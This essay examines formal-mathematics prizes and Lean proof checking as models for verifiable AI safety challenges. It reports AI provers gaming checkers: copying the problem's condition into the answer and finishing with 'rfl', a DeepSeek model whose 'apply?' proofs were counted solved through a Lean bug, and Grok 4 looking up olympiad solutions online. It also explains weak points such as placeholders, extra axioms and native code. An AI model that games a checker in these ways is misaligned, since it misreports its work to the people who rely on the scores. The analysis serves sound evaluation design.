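# Formal mathematics prizes as models for safety challenges with machine-checked answers

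## What is a mechanically checkable answer, and why would a prize want one?

A mechanically checkable answer is one that a computer program can mark right or wrong by a fixed procedure, with no human judgement during marking. Multiple-choice tests have worked this way for decades. In mathematics, software can now check a whole proof step by step, not only the final number. Contests for AI systems use both kinds of marking. In 2019, the IMO Grand Challenge called for an AI system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a program would check. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize compares numerical answers with a key.

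People who worry about the safety of AI systems have a reason to study these contests. Claims that a system is safe usually rest on tests and expert opinion, which both leave plenty of room for argument. If someone wrote "this system is safe" as a theorem and offered a prize for a proof, a program could check the entries, and nobody would have to take a developer's word. Whether that could work depends on what makes the results of mathematics contests certain, and on which part of the work people still have to do.

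### Three ways to mark a mathematical answer

The easiest way to check a final answer is to compare it with a key. The organiser knows that the answer is 204, the entrant submits a number, and a script checks whether the two match. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for evaluating language models that uses this method for AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, two contests for strong high-school students with 63 problems in total. Marking takes very little work, but the script has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The automatic matcher in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this with 98.9 percent accuracy.

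Marking only the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess, or a pattern spotted in small cases, earns the same mark as a proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), researchers collected cases in which language models had reached the right final answer, then checked the accompanying proofs by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy but differed significantly in how often a correct answer came with a valid proof. Newer models have since replaced these, and the gap may well be smaller for them, but final-answer marking still can't detect it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that mathematicians typically reject a result that rests on faulty reasoning, even when the number is correct. Final-answer marking also doesn't work for problems that begin "prove that", because they have no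 number to match.

Expert graders compare a written proof with a marking scheme and with their own understanding of the problem, which takes skilled people's time. To mark one university contest of ten problems, MathArena's graders wrote a scheme for each problem and then read every solution against it. *Beyond Benchmarks* calls human evaluation the most reliable method for written proofs but concedes that it scales badly. Graders can also miss a gap, read too harshly, or be biased for or against the author. When MathArena's team entered AI-written solutions in the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, the official jury did not know that a language model had produced them, while the jury of the 2025 Putnam contest did. It is hard to say how much this knowledge affects a grader, which is a reason to want a marking method that it cannot affect.

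A language model can grade proofs in place of a person. Scores from the proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* closely matched those of experts, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. But model judges have systematic biases, including one toward their own output, so after a panel of models graded solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena's staff reviewed every solution by hand.

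Formal checking tests whether a proof proves a formal statement, which is a mathematical claim written in the language of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that checks theorems and proofs written in a formal language by people or AI systems. Lean is the one most used in AI contests. *FormalProofBench* (2026) has a typical format. Each task pairs a problem in words with a formal statement in Lean, and the model has 40 turns to submit a proof. It passes if Lean accepts the proof and fails otherwise.

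Most of the work in this method falls on the entrant, who has to spell out steps that a human reader would accept without detail. Agent systems built for the task can spend over $50 on a single problem, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The extra work used to be a severe handicap. In 2025 the best formal prover in *The Open Proof Corpus* solved under 19 percent of PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems, and models that wrote ordinary prose did far better. That handicap has shrunk quickly. *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a blog post from September 2026, reports that OpenAI had formulated its claimed Navier–Stokes results fully in Lean, and that Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and drawn very little attention.

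The organiser must also have each problem written correctly in the formal language. Barring faults in the checker itself, the machine will reject a flawed argument, but it will accept a flawless argument for the wrong claim, which is the characteristic error of formal checking. An expert grader who reads the problem in words can notice that an entrant has answered a different question, but a proof checker can't, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

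### A theorem, its proof and the kernel

A short example makes this concrete. The textbook that accompanies Lean proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. With the variables renamed, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩ => ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
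```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even when *n* = 2*k* for some number *k*. The theorem comes next, and its statement is everything before the sign `:=`. Its two assumptions are that the natural number *m* is even and that the natural number *n* is even. The claim, which follows the last colon in the statement, is that *m* + *n* is even.

Everything after `:=` is the proof. It uses the numbers *r* and *s* from the assumptions, whose doubles are *m* and *n*, to construct *r* + *s*, whose double is *m* + *n*. The instruction that begins with `rw` makes Lean substitute and multiply out, which proves that 2*r* + 2*s* = 2(*r* + *s*).

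A theorem can be stated formally without its proof. ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), an introduction from a Berlin research institute, states the same theorem for all integers and puts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unwritten proof, where the proof should go. In a formal-to-formal contest, where the system receives a formal statement and must return a formal proof, the entrant gets more or less such a file and has to replace `sorry` with a proof.

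Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects the result and does nothing else. Other parts of Lean first translate the text above into a spare core language, so the kernel's input contains no English. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same arrangement: a theorem statement corresponds to a type, a proof becomes a term, and the kernel checks that the term has the type. A type is a description that a term must fit to count as a proof. *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, uses the number 1 to show that 3 is odd, since 3 = 2·1 + 1. If the proof used 2 instead, the kernel would reject it.

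If the definition in the example used `3 * k` instead of `2 * k`, a change of one character, the same proof would still work and the kernel would still accept `even_plus_even`, but the theorem would be about multiples of three. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because the kernel only checks that the proof proves the statement under the given definition. It can't check that `IsEven` means "even", because what people intended the name to mean isn't part of its input.

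A formal statement is *faithful* when it means the same as the problem in words. The altered theorem is valid but unfaithful. Lean's reference manual tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It lists human error in the statement as a risk that remains even after the most stringent checks it describes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, proposes judging any claimed result by whether it has a faithful formal statement and a checked proof that others can replay.

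Checking for faithfulness takes a person who knows both the mathematics and the formal language. It gets harder when an AI model also translates the statement from ordinary language into the formal one, which is called autoformalization. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* remarks that nobody needs to write Lean code any more, since AI can generate it. One reader replied that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized". Another, asked how far to trust the Navier–Stokes proof, thought a miscoded problem statement was more likely than a bug in Lean. These are only blog comments, but the reasoning is sound, because many people use the kernel and try to break it, while perhaps a handful ever read a given formal statement closely.

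### Hard to find, cheap to check

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a few dozen divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking is even larger for proofs. At each step, a person or system searching for a proof must choose among a huge number of possible moves, most of which lead nowhere. The finished proof records only the moves that worked, and a checker applies fixed rules to each.

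The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, gives an idea of how long checking takes. Lean's official kernel checks all of Mathlib, the community's library of formalised mathematics built over years, in 33.7 minutes of standardised processor time. The fastest checker listed takes 63 seconds. The official kernel takes 11.2 minutes on a 1.5-gigabyte test named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Some proofs can take longer because they require the checker to do a long calculation, so a contest needs a time limit. Still, an organiser can check every entry and recheck it with a different checker if anyone disputes the result.

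This means a prize organiser need not trust the entrants. *What is the kernel?*, an explainer on Lean's internals, quotes the principle behind this, the de Bruijn criterion: proof assistants may search for a proof using procedures of any complexity, provided they end up with a proof in a small core language. Anyone who doubts the result can then ignore the search and rely on the small checker. An entrant can therefore find a proof with a secret model, a buggy script or luck. Mathematicians also benefit from not having to trust each other. De Moura told the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that what mathematicians love most about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met.

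Organisers also hope for fewer disputes. In *F2F* (Commelin, Massot and colleagues, 2019), a public forum discussion of the IMO Grand Challenge, Daniel Selsam, answering for the proposal, explained that its planners wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance. He feared that using human judges instead of the Lean kernel would make it hard to prevent controversy after the test. Johan Commelin had raised a fair objection, that if Lean did the scoring, human judges would be unable to say why a machine's solution deserved a gold medal. A checked proof can be correct without explaining anything to its readers. This is a real loss for a prize that rewards insight, but probably acceptable for one that only has to establish whether a claim is true.

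An automatic score can also be used to train language models, not just to pick a winner. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. A kernel can score millions of attempts, far more than human graders could. But training also makes it more important that the formal statement be faithful to the real problem. If an unfaithful statement is easier to prove, training will reward the easy proof every time.

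### From theorems to specifications

This machinery also applies outside pure mathematics. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, describes formal verification as covering both ordinary theorems and claims that hardware, software and network protocols meet their specifications. A specification is a formal description of what a program or system must do or must never do. It takes the place of the theorem statement, and the proof shows that the system meets it.

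A hasty specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. Requiring the output to contain exactly the entries of the input, each the same number of times, rules that program out but still sets no limit on running time. *Specification adequacy* is the degree to which a specification captures what the people who rely on it want, and a proof assistant's kernel does not measure it.

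Adequacy resembles faithfulness, but it is harder to establish. A sceptic can compare a formal olympiad problem with the original, which a committee wrote in words whose meaning mathematicians agree on. A safety requirement often has no original with an agreed meaning. For example, "The system must not cause serious harm" leaves open what counts as harm, to whom, over how long and in what surroundings. Whoever writes the specification has to settle all of that before there is anything to prove.

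Entrants in a safety challenge are poor candidates to vouch for the statement to be proved, because they want to win and the weakest statement is the easiest to prove. The organiser could write the statement instead, but then everyone who relies on the result also relies on the organiser's judgement of what safety requires, which a proof checker cannot check.

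## How were the two olympiad prizes to be scored, and how did they turn out?

The IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize had the same goal, an AI system that performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). At the IMO, high-school students attempt three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. Graders read the written proofs and can give partial credit for incomplete solutions. The Grand Challenge planned to replace these graders with Lean's kernel, while the AIMO prize started with a script that compares numbers.

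### The rules of the Grand Challenge

De Moura (2019) announced the *IMO Grand Challenge* on the Lean community's forum. When a reader asked about a reward, he offered glory, "AI legend status" and seven-digit salaries, but no prize money.

The organisers proposed preliminary rules on the IMO Grand Challenge page. They chose the formal-to-formal format, in Lean, "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules". Lean's kernel had to be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, which they estimated was roughly how long a human judge spends on one solution. Only a proof that relies on an enormous calculation would come near this limit, since the kernel can now check all of Mathlib in about half an hour.

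There was no partial credit. The organisers gave no reason, but the format hardly allows it, since the kernel rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects a hopeless one.

The system would have the same four and a half hours per session as a student, with no limit on computing power. The time limit makes its score comparable with a student's. The organisers presumably left the hardware unlimited because they wanted to find out whether a machine could do this at all.

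Developers also had to release the system as open source before the first day of the olympiad, in a form that others could easily rerun. Developers who release a program before seeing the problems can't include the solutions in it, and a rerun would expose a hidden human helper. The last rule, which barred the system from querying the internet, is still needed. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, a forum thread that Myers (2025) began, Ralph Furman reported that the app version of Grok 4, xAI's model, searched online for the olympiad problem and its solution.

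Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that a machine found it in time, offline and without help. People have to supervise the contest to enforce those rules.

### Nobody ran it

Daniel Selsam wrote on the Lean forum that he wanted to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s". ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose yearly contest shaped AI research in the 2010s. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, responded by asking whether the challenge would be a yearly competition or a benchmark that researchers could use at any time. Selsam replied that he agreed with Rute that the main question was simply whether a computer can win IMO gold and what that would take.

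He also listed problems with the rules. The IMO was too hard to show early progress, so he suggested testing systems on easier olympiads first. Another member of the forum said he would be extremely impressed if a system scored a single point out of 42. Some systems might be impossible to package for the organisers to run, so the organisers would have to rely on an honour code. They might also have to relax the open-source rule if the winner was one organisation's billion-dollar neural network. And the Lean community was still a long way from being able even to state geometry problems.

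Selsam also bet that the committee would accept a win by a team that used problems and proofs in ordinary language, with no formal step in between. On this view, the Lean requirement was a way to avoid arguments about scoring and not part of the goal.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result with proofs in ordinary language. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, wrote that the system failed two of the Grand Challenge's criteria, the use of Lean and reproducibility. Another member suggested relaxing both. Thaman objected that nobody can waive agreed criteria after the event, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician involved in the challenge, wrote that its intent was "absolutely to demand" proof assistants and open-source methods. Buzzard's account is hard to reconcile with what Selsam had said four years earlier.

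No one had to resolve the disagreement, because no one claimed to have won. Forum members said the rules were never officially established and called the challenge "sort of dead". Nobody seems to have run it as a contest with official formal statements, a way to enter and a verdict. The organisers had settled how to check a proof, but the harder part was encoding the problems in Lean, and their page still listed a proposal for that as forthcoming.

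### Problems that ask for an answer

Some olympiad problems begin "prove that", while others begin "determine all" and require the contestant to find the answer and prove it correct. These "determine" problems are awkward for a formal-to-formal contest, because the theorem to be proved has to include the answer.

Take a toy problem: determine all natural numbers *n* for which *n*² + 6 = 5*n*. The answer is 2 and 3. The organiser could ask for a proof that the set of such numbers equals {2, 3}, but this gives the answer away. The alternative is to leave two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof:

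```lean
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n} = answer := by
  sorry
```

An honest entrant fills the first blank with `{2, 3}` and then proves that this set equals the one in the question. An entrant could cheat by filling it with `{n : ℕ | n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n}`, which restates the question. The theorem is then that a set equals itself, and Lean's kernel accepts the one-word proof `rfl`.

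Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* illustrates the loophole with Fermat's Last Theorem. The problem is to determine the exponents *n* for which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and the proper answer is {1, 2}. Mathematicians took about 350 years to prove this, but an entrant who simply restated the condition as the answer would get a one-line proof past the type checker.

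When the answer is a short list of numbers, a script could block this trick by requiring numerals. But an answer can also be a family of functions or a curve described in terms of other points, and Myers knows of no general form that a program could test for. His conventions therefore call for a human reviewer to decide whether the answer is genuine, so the Grand Challenge could not have left all the scoring to the kernel unless it gave entrants the answers.

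Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems for IMO 2024, wants olympiad problems stated in Lean in "standard mode", where the AI system has to find whatever a human contestant would have to find, and not in "easy mode", where the formal statement contains the answer. He wants each statement to cover everything the original asks for, including both directions of an "if and only if", and to have no explanatory comments, because students don't get any. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, which he posted six months before the 2025 olympiad, Myers (2025) also asked that all entrants in a given year use a single Lean version of the problems.

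This last request matters because two formal statements can both be faithful and still differ in difficulty. Furman wondered, for example, whether the first problem of IMO 2025 would be easier to solve if stated with whole numbers rather than points in the plane. Entrants who write their own statements can choose the version that suits their system, even without meaning to. In Myers's view, developers who report formal-to-formal results without a shared version have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

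Myers wrote out the IMO 2025 problems in Lean, and all five outside geometry were "determine" problems. An organiser who chose easy mode would have given entrants part of the solution to five of the six problems.

The same loophole could appear in a safety challenge. Suppose the organiser asks entrants to find the set of starting conditions from which a robot never hits a person, and to prove the answer correct. An entrant could define the set as "all starting conditions from which the robot never hits a person". The proof would be immediate and valid, but the robot's owner still wouldn't know which starting conditions are safe. If a safety challenge lets entrants supply part of the statement, either a person must check what they supply or the answer format must be too narrow to allow a restatement of the question.

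### What happens when the answer is withheld

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, measured how well AI systems perform when they must supply both the answer and the proof. They had Lean experts rewrite two existing benchmarks to remove the answers from the statements and correct some faulty ones. They also included two benchmarks that already offered versions without the answers.

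Their system uses two models. GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model, solves the problem in ordinary language, reviews its solution up to 30 times and writes the answer into the first blank. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then gets 32 attempts to prove the completed statement. The table gives the results for problems that ask for an answer.

| Benchmark | Source of the problems | Problems asking for an answer | Correct answers found | Answers found and proved in Lean |
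|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University contest | 340 | 293 | 19 |
| CombiBench | Combinatorics, school to university level | 45 | 32 | 1 |
| miniF2F-Hard | Textbooks and school contests | 197 | 197 | 168 |
| FIMO-Hard | Problems shortlisted for the IMO | 70 | 43 | 0 |

Finding the answers was mostly easier than proving them. On PutnamBench, the two-model system found 86 percent of the answers but proved under 6 percent of them. Hiding the answers reduced the number of proofs less than one might expect. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 43 of the 660 problems when the statements contained the answers, while the two-model system proved 36 without them.

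When the prover had to fill both blanks itself, it solved 57 of the 244 miniF2F problems, against 201 for the two-model system, in which a language model finds the answer first. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of training on such tasks. They also frequently saw the trick Myers had warned about, in which a model copies the problem's condition into the answer and finishes with `rfl`, so they had to check these results by hand to remove the spurious proofs. The two-model design prevents the trick because the prover never sees an empty answer.

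The figures are for open models that newer systems have since overtaken, so the gap between answers and proofs may well have narrowed. The benchmark problems are also public and could have been in the models' training data, which would make the perfect score for miniF2F answers less impressive. The spurious proofs are the more lasting finding, because the models found the loophole while attempting ordinary contest problems, without anyone designing an attack.

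### The AIMO prize

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023 to encourage the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically. Its advisory committee includes the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao. The $5 million grand prize is for the first AI model to perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal in an AIMO-approved competition. Smaller progress prizes reward steps toward that goal.

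On the day news of the prize reached the Lean forum, Renshaw (2023) noted in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* that AIMO differed greatly from the Grand Challenge by framing its contest as informal-to-informal, with both problems and solutions in ordinary language. For the progress prizes, AIMO asked only for a number as the solution. Entrants submit their system to Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, which runs it on problems they haven't seen and compares its answers with a key.

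The first progress prize opened in April 2024 with a pool of $1.048 million. According to the AIMO Prize, the top five teams would share $253,952 if they met minimum standards. The rest would go to the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public leaderboard, which entrants could watch during the contest, and the private one, which decided the ranking. If no team did, the remainder would roll over to the next year. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

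Team Numina won $131,072 in a field of 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Wizwand's *AIMO*, a machine-compiled table of results, lists the team's score as 29 out of 50.

For the second prize, AIMO raised the difficulty to that of national olympiads. The announcement, which Rute (2024) shared with the forum in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, promised 100 new problems that would be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation or guesswork would not solve them. A team from the chip maker NVIDIA won $262,144 with a score of 34 out of 50. NVIDIA reports in *Math Test?* that its system had five hours on four L4 processors, a modest type of data-centre chip.

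The third contest opened in late 2025 with problems up to IMO level. Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, listed the first-place prize as about $270,000 and the award for scoring 47 out of 50 as $1,589,248. By the beginning of December, an entry had reached 38 on the public leaderboard. Nakago (2026), a member of one of the competing teams, said in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody reached 47. Wizwand lists the winning score as 46, which is consistent with Nakago's account but is weak evidence until Kaggle or AIMO confirms it.

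### What matching numbers gains and loses

In the third contest every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999. This closed the loophole in "determine" problems, because entrants couldn't restate the question as their answer. Entrants also didn't need to know Lean, which helps explain how the contest could attract more than a thousand teams. The organiser didn't have to translate the problems into formal statements, so there was no risk of mistranslation.

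On the other hand, problems that ask for a proof must be rewritten so that the answer is a number, and the organiser must already know that number. This is no obstacle for an olympiad, but it makes the method almost unusable for a safety challenge, because the organisers are running it to find out whether the system is safe.

Number matching also changes what entrants work on. Most teams in the third contest had their model attempt each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. Nakago points out that an openly available model, given 20 attempts at each problem, found the correct answer at least once on enough problems to reach 47. But an entrant may submit only one answer per problem, and picking the right one was the hard part. Voting can even do worse than a single attempt. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent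 of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts almost always fails.

A proof checker would remove this difficulty, because an entrant with a checked proof knows which answer to submit. In that sense the AIMO contests also had a verification problem, but for the entrants rather than the organiser.

Luck also affected the ranking. Kaggle presented the problems one at a time in random order, so a system had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what was still to come. Nakago found that risky time management lowered a system's average score but spread its results more widely, and only the top results win money. In his example, if 200 teams take the risky approach, about four of them reach 45, and a steadier system with a higher average has almost no chance of beating them all. He suggests showing all the problems at the start, or letting entrants submit several answers with a confidence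 level for each. Although every individual mark in such a contest is beyond dispute, the order of the top teams may be a poor measure of whose system is best at mathematics.

### Back to human graders

In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and "expert proof grading". Entrants may build only on OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, three families of language models whose makers publish much of the training process along with the usual model weights.

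The announcement gives no reason for the return to human graders. One likely motive is the grand prize, because an IMO gold medal is an award for written proofs and a list of correct numbers can't establish that a model deserves one. The organisers may also have drawn the same lesson as Nakago about guessing and luck, though his talk came a month later. They may have chosen experts over Lean because small open models would probably struggle to write Lean proofs at this level, and because six problems per entry are few enough for people to read. Buzzard, who advises AIMO, had told the Lean forum during the third contest that it had "nothing to do with Lean".

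AIMO does not appear to have awarded the $5 million grand prize. The olympiad results below show that ability is no longer the obstacle. But the best-known gold-level systems are closed, and a winner has to enter an AIMO-approved competition. The June contest is similar enough to the IMO to serve as a rehearsal, but the announcement doesn't connect it with the grand prize.

### What happened at the olympiad itself

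Google DeepMind came closest to the Grand Challenge's format in 2024. It combined AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, with AlphaGeometry, which handles geometry, and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result.

People translated the problems into Lean by hand, but AlphaProof had to find the answers to the "determine" problems itself. As Rute recalled in Myers's thread, Google's Gemini model suggested candidate answers, the system translated them into Lean, and AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each one. It usually disproved wrong candidates quickly, so it could concentrate on the good ones. But the work took far longer than the Grand Challenge would have allowed. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the four solved problems took two to three days.

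In 2025 most entrants gave up formal proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and scored 35 points. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to the blog post *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*.

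The IMO's own graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president publicly confirmed the result and praised the solutions as clear and precise. OpenAI didn't enter officially and cited marks from three outside medalists, as GDN Online reported. There is no particular reason to doubt those medalists, but a company announcing its own result based on outside grading is the kind of arrangement the Grand Challenge wanted to make unnecessary.

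OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the IMO had offered months in advance to give the company Lean versions of the problems right after the competition. OpenAI declined because it had no plans to use Lean.

Some developers did submit formal proofs. Harmonic, a start-up, claimed gold-level performance for its system Aristotle, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached medal level. Liu and colleagues note that these formal systems relied on extensive computer search and finished some solutions only after the official deadline. Under the Grand Challenge's time limit, those late solutions would have earned nothing.

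Scores had risen again by 2026, though the evidence for them varies widely. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect 42, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and allowed no human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that this ruled out human selection among several solutions, and that the assessment was separate from the students' contest. Official grading is plausible, but the companies announced both scores themselves.

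*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports a lower score in much more detail. A system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models entered officially, and IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The Grand Challenge allowed no partial credit, so under its rules the system would have scored 28 and earned silver. Gold would have required five complete solutions.

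The Nemotron run used about 4,800 processor-hours on high-end chips for six problems. NVIDIA's winning entry in the second AIMO contest had 20 processor-hours on much weaker chips for 50 problems. Winning a gold medal at the IMO with no limit on hardware is therefore quite a different achievement from scoring high on Kaggle, even when the problems look alike.

Unofficial tests are harder to interpret. Deedy Das, an investor, wrote on LinkedIn that four leading models had all scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself, but a social-media post is weak evidence for 24 perfect proofs. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. It tested five models and gave seven points for a complete argument and zero if any essential step lacked a proof. A different AI model audited each solution, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic,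 was the only model to complete the contest both in its developer's own agent software and in AutoFyn's. Another model, GLM 5.2, rose from an average of 20.7 points to 32.0 when only the agent software changed. A claim that "the model" won gold therefore leaves out the agent software, which can account for a good part of the score.

### How much a proof checker decided

Lean checked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024 and those of a few formal entrants in 2025. Human graders, not Lean, marked the well-known gold-level results of 2025 and Nemotron's official result in 2026. No prize has yet depended on a formal proof of an olympiad problem.

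Even the formal entries depended on people more than their developers suggested. Harmonic wrote in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that its proofs "did not require human checking since they were formally verified". That is fair for the proofs alone, but someone still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the olympiad's problems. Since all five problems outside geometry asked for an answer, someone also had to check that each answer didn't just restate the question.

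Lean lost ground partly because writing formal proofs was slower and more expensive. Language models also improved faster in ordinary language than most people on the Lean forum had expected. Forum member Eric Wieser thought the wider public had come to see formal proof as "a weird restriction". I suspect the olympiad's own graders mattered at least as much as these factors.

The IMO has marked written proofs for decades, and contestants and mathematicians accept its verdicts. Once it agreed to mark AI entries too, developers could get a credible score without writing any Lean. Each entry had only six proofs, so human grading was not much of a burden.

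No jury has spent decades marking proofs that AI systems are safe, as olympiad juries have with mathematical proofs, and developers, regulators and critics would probably not accept the same graders. The case for a proof checker is therefore stronger for a safety challenge than it was for the olympiad.

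## What does a proof checker certify, and where can the scoring still fail?

A proof checker would give a safety challenge a narrow guarantee, since its kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call this check the "trust boundary" of a benchmark and argue that people have to validate everything before and after it by other means. That includes the formal statement, which may not faithfully express the intended problem, and the software that turns the kernel's result into a score.

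The *trusted code base* is all the software that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. A small kernel helps keep the trusted code base small, but a contest also runs a lot of other software.

### From file to score

A submission starts as a text file. Lean's parser turns the text into a structured expression, using rules of notation that the file itself can extend. The next stage, elaboration, fills in what the author left implicit and runs the tactics, small programs such as `rw` that construct parts of a proof. The result is a proof term for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten Lean's soundness, as Lean's documentation points out. (A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement.)

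This protects against mistakes but not sabotage. Anyone can write new tactics, and a tactic can do whatever a program can on the computer that runs it, including altering files. An organiser who compiles a submission is therefore running the entrant's code, and has to trust either the entrant or the software that isolates the code.

The kernel then checks the proof term. The organiser has to trust the kernel's code, the logic it implements and the machine it runs on. The next thing to check is the list of axioms, the statements that the proof assumes without proving. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and a theorem that depends on any other can be trusted only as far as that axiom can. The harness, the software around the checker, also has to confirm that the submission proves the official theorem and not a similar-looking one. Finally, the harness counts the successes and reports a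 score. A badly written harness can award a point even when the kernel has neither accepted nor rejected the proof.

Lean's reference manual recommends different checks depending on how far the user trusts the proof's author. For everyday work, the blue tick marks in the editor are enough. They mean that the kernel accepted a proof that follows from whatever the file and its imports declare, so they appear even when an imported theorem has no proof. Printing the list of axioms reveals the missing proof. A program called lean4checker also replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches tactics that add a theorem to Lean's records without a check. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a fourth, stricter procedure. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which would include every entry in an AI contest, even those submitted honestly.

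### Placeholders, axioms and native code

The simplest fault is a proof that cites something nobody has proved. Lean lets later code use a theorem whose proof is only the placeholder `sorry` as if it were proved, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing the problem's own unproved statement. An axiom declared in the file creates the same opening. An automated search by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of an axiom or placeholder in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. The count doesn't show that any prover used these opportunities to cheat.

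The organiser can fix this by listing the axioms behind each proof and rejecting any proof that uses an unapproved one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend writing problems with `proof_wanted`, a Lean keyword that displays a statement without letting other proofs cite it.

Proofs that need a long calculation cause a subtler problem. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. Anyone relying on the proof must then trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, along with every faster substitute that a programmer has supplied for a library function. If a substitute gives a different answer from the original function, an entrant can use the discrepancy to prove something false. Bugs of this kind have led to proofs of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that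 is never true and that implies every other statement.

Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each calculation done by native evaluation, so the axiom list shows exactly which results a proof assumes without proving. Independent checkers can't confirm these results because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A contest can ban native evaluation, which is probably a minor restriction for olympiad problems. The ban might be more limiting for a safety challenge, because it would rule out `bv_decide`, a tactic that handles the fixed-width arithmetic found in real hardware and software. Lean's manual describes such specific uses of native evaluation as generally trustworthy.

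### Three proofs that never reached the kernel

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover in two sizes. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The smaller one, with about a hundredth as many parameters, solved 13 that the larger had missed, bringing the total to 62. The paper presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The smaller model often used Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, while the larger model did not.

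At least two of those 13 proofs were invalid. They contained `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that might help, and which people normally replace with whatever it finds. If they leave it in, it acts as a placeholder, and Lean normally prints a warning. In these proofs, the steps with cardinal numbers also caused an error in Lean's system of type levels. In versions before 4.20.0, the two together made Lean abandon the theorem before sending it to the kernel or printing the warning. Because there was no error message, the evaluation counted the problems as solved.

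Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault in at least three of the claimed proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. The kernel made no mistake in these cases, since it never received the theorem. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a proof-search tool that bans `apply?` by default, suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit the tactic while the larger one did not. That would explain the smaller model's odd advantage with cardinal numbers, although nobody seems to have traced how the behavior arose in training.

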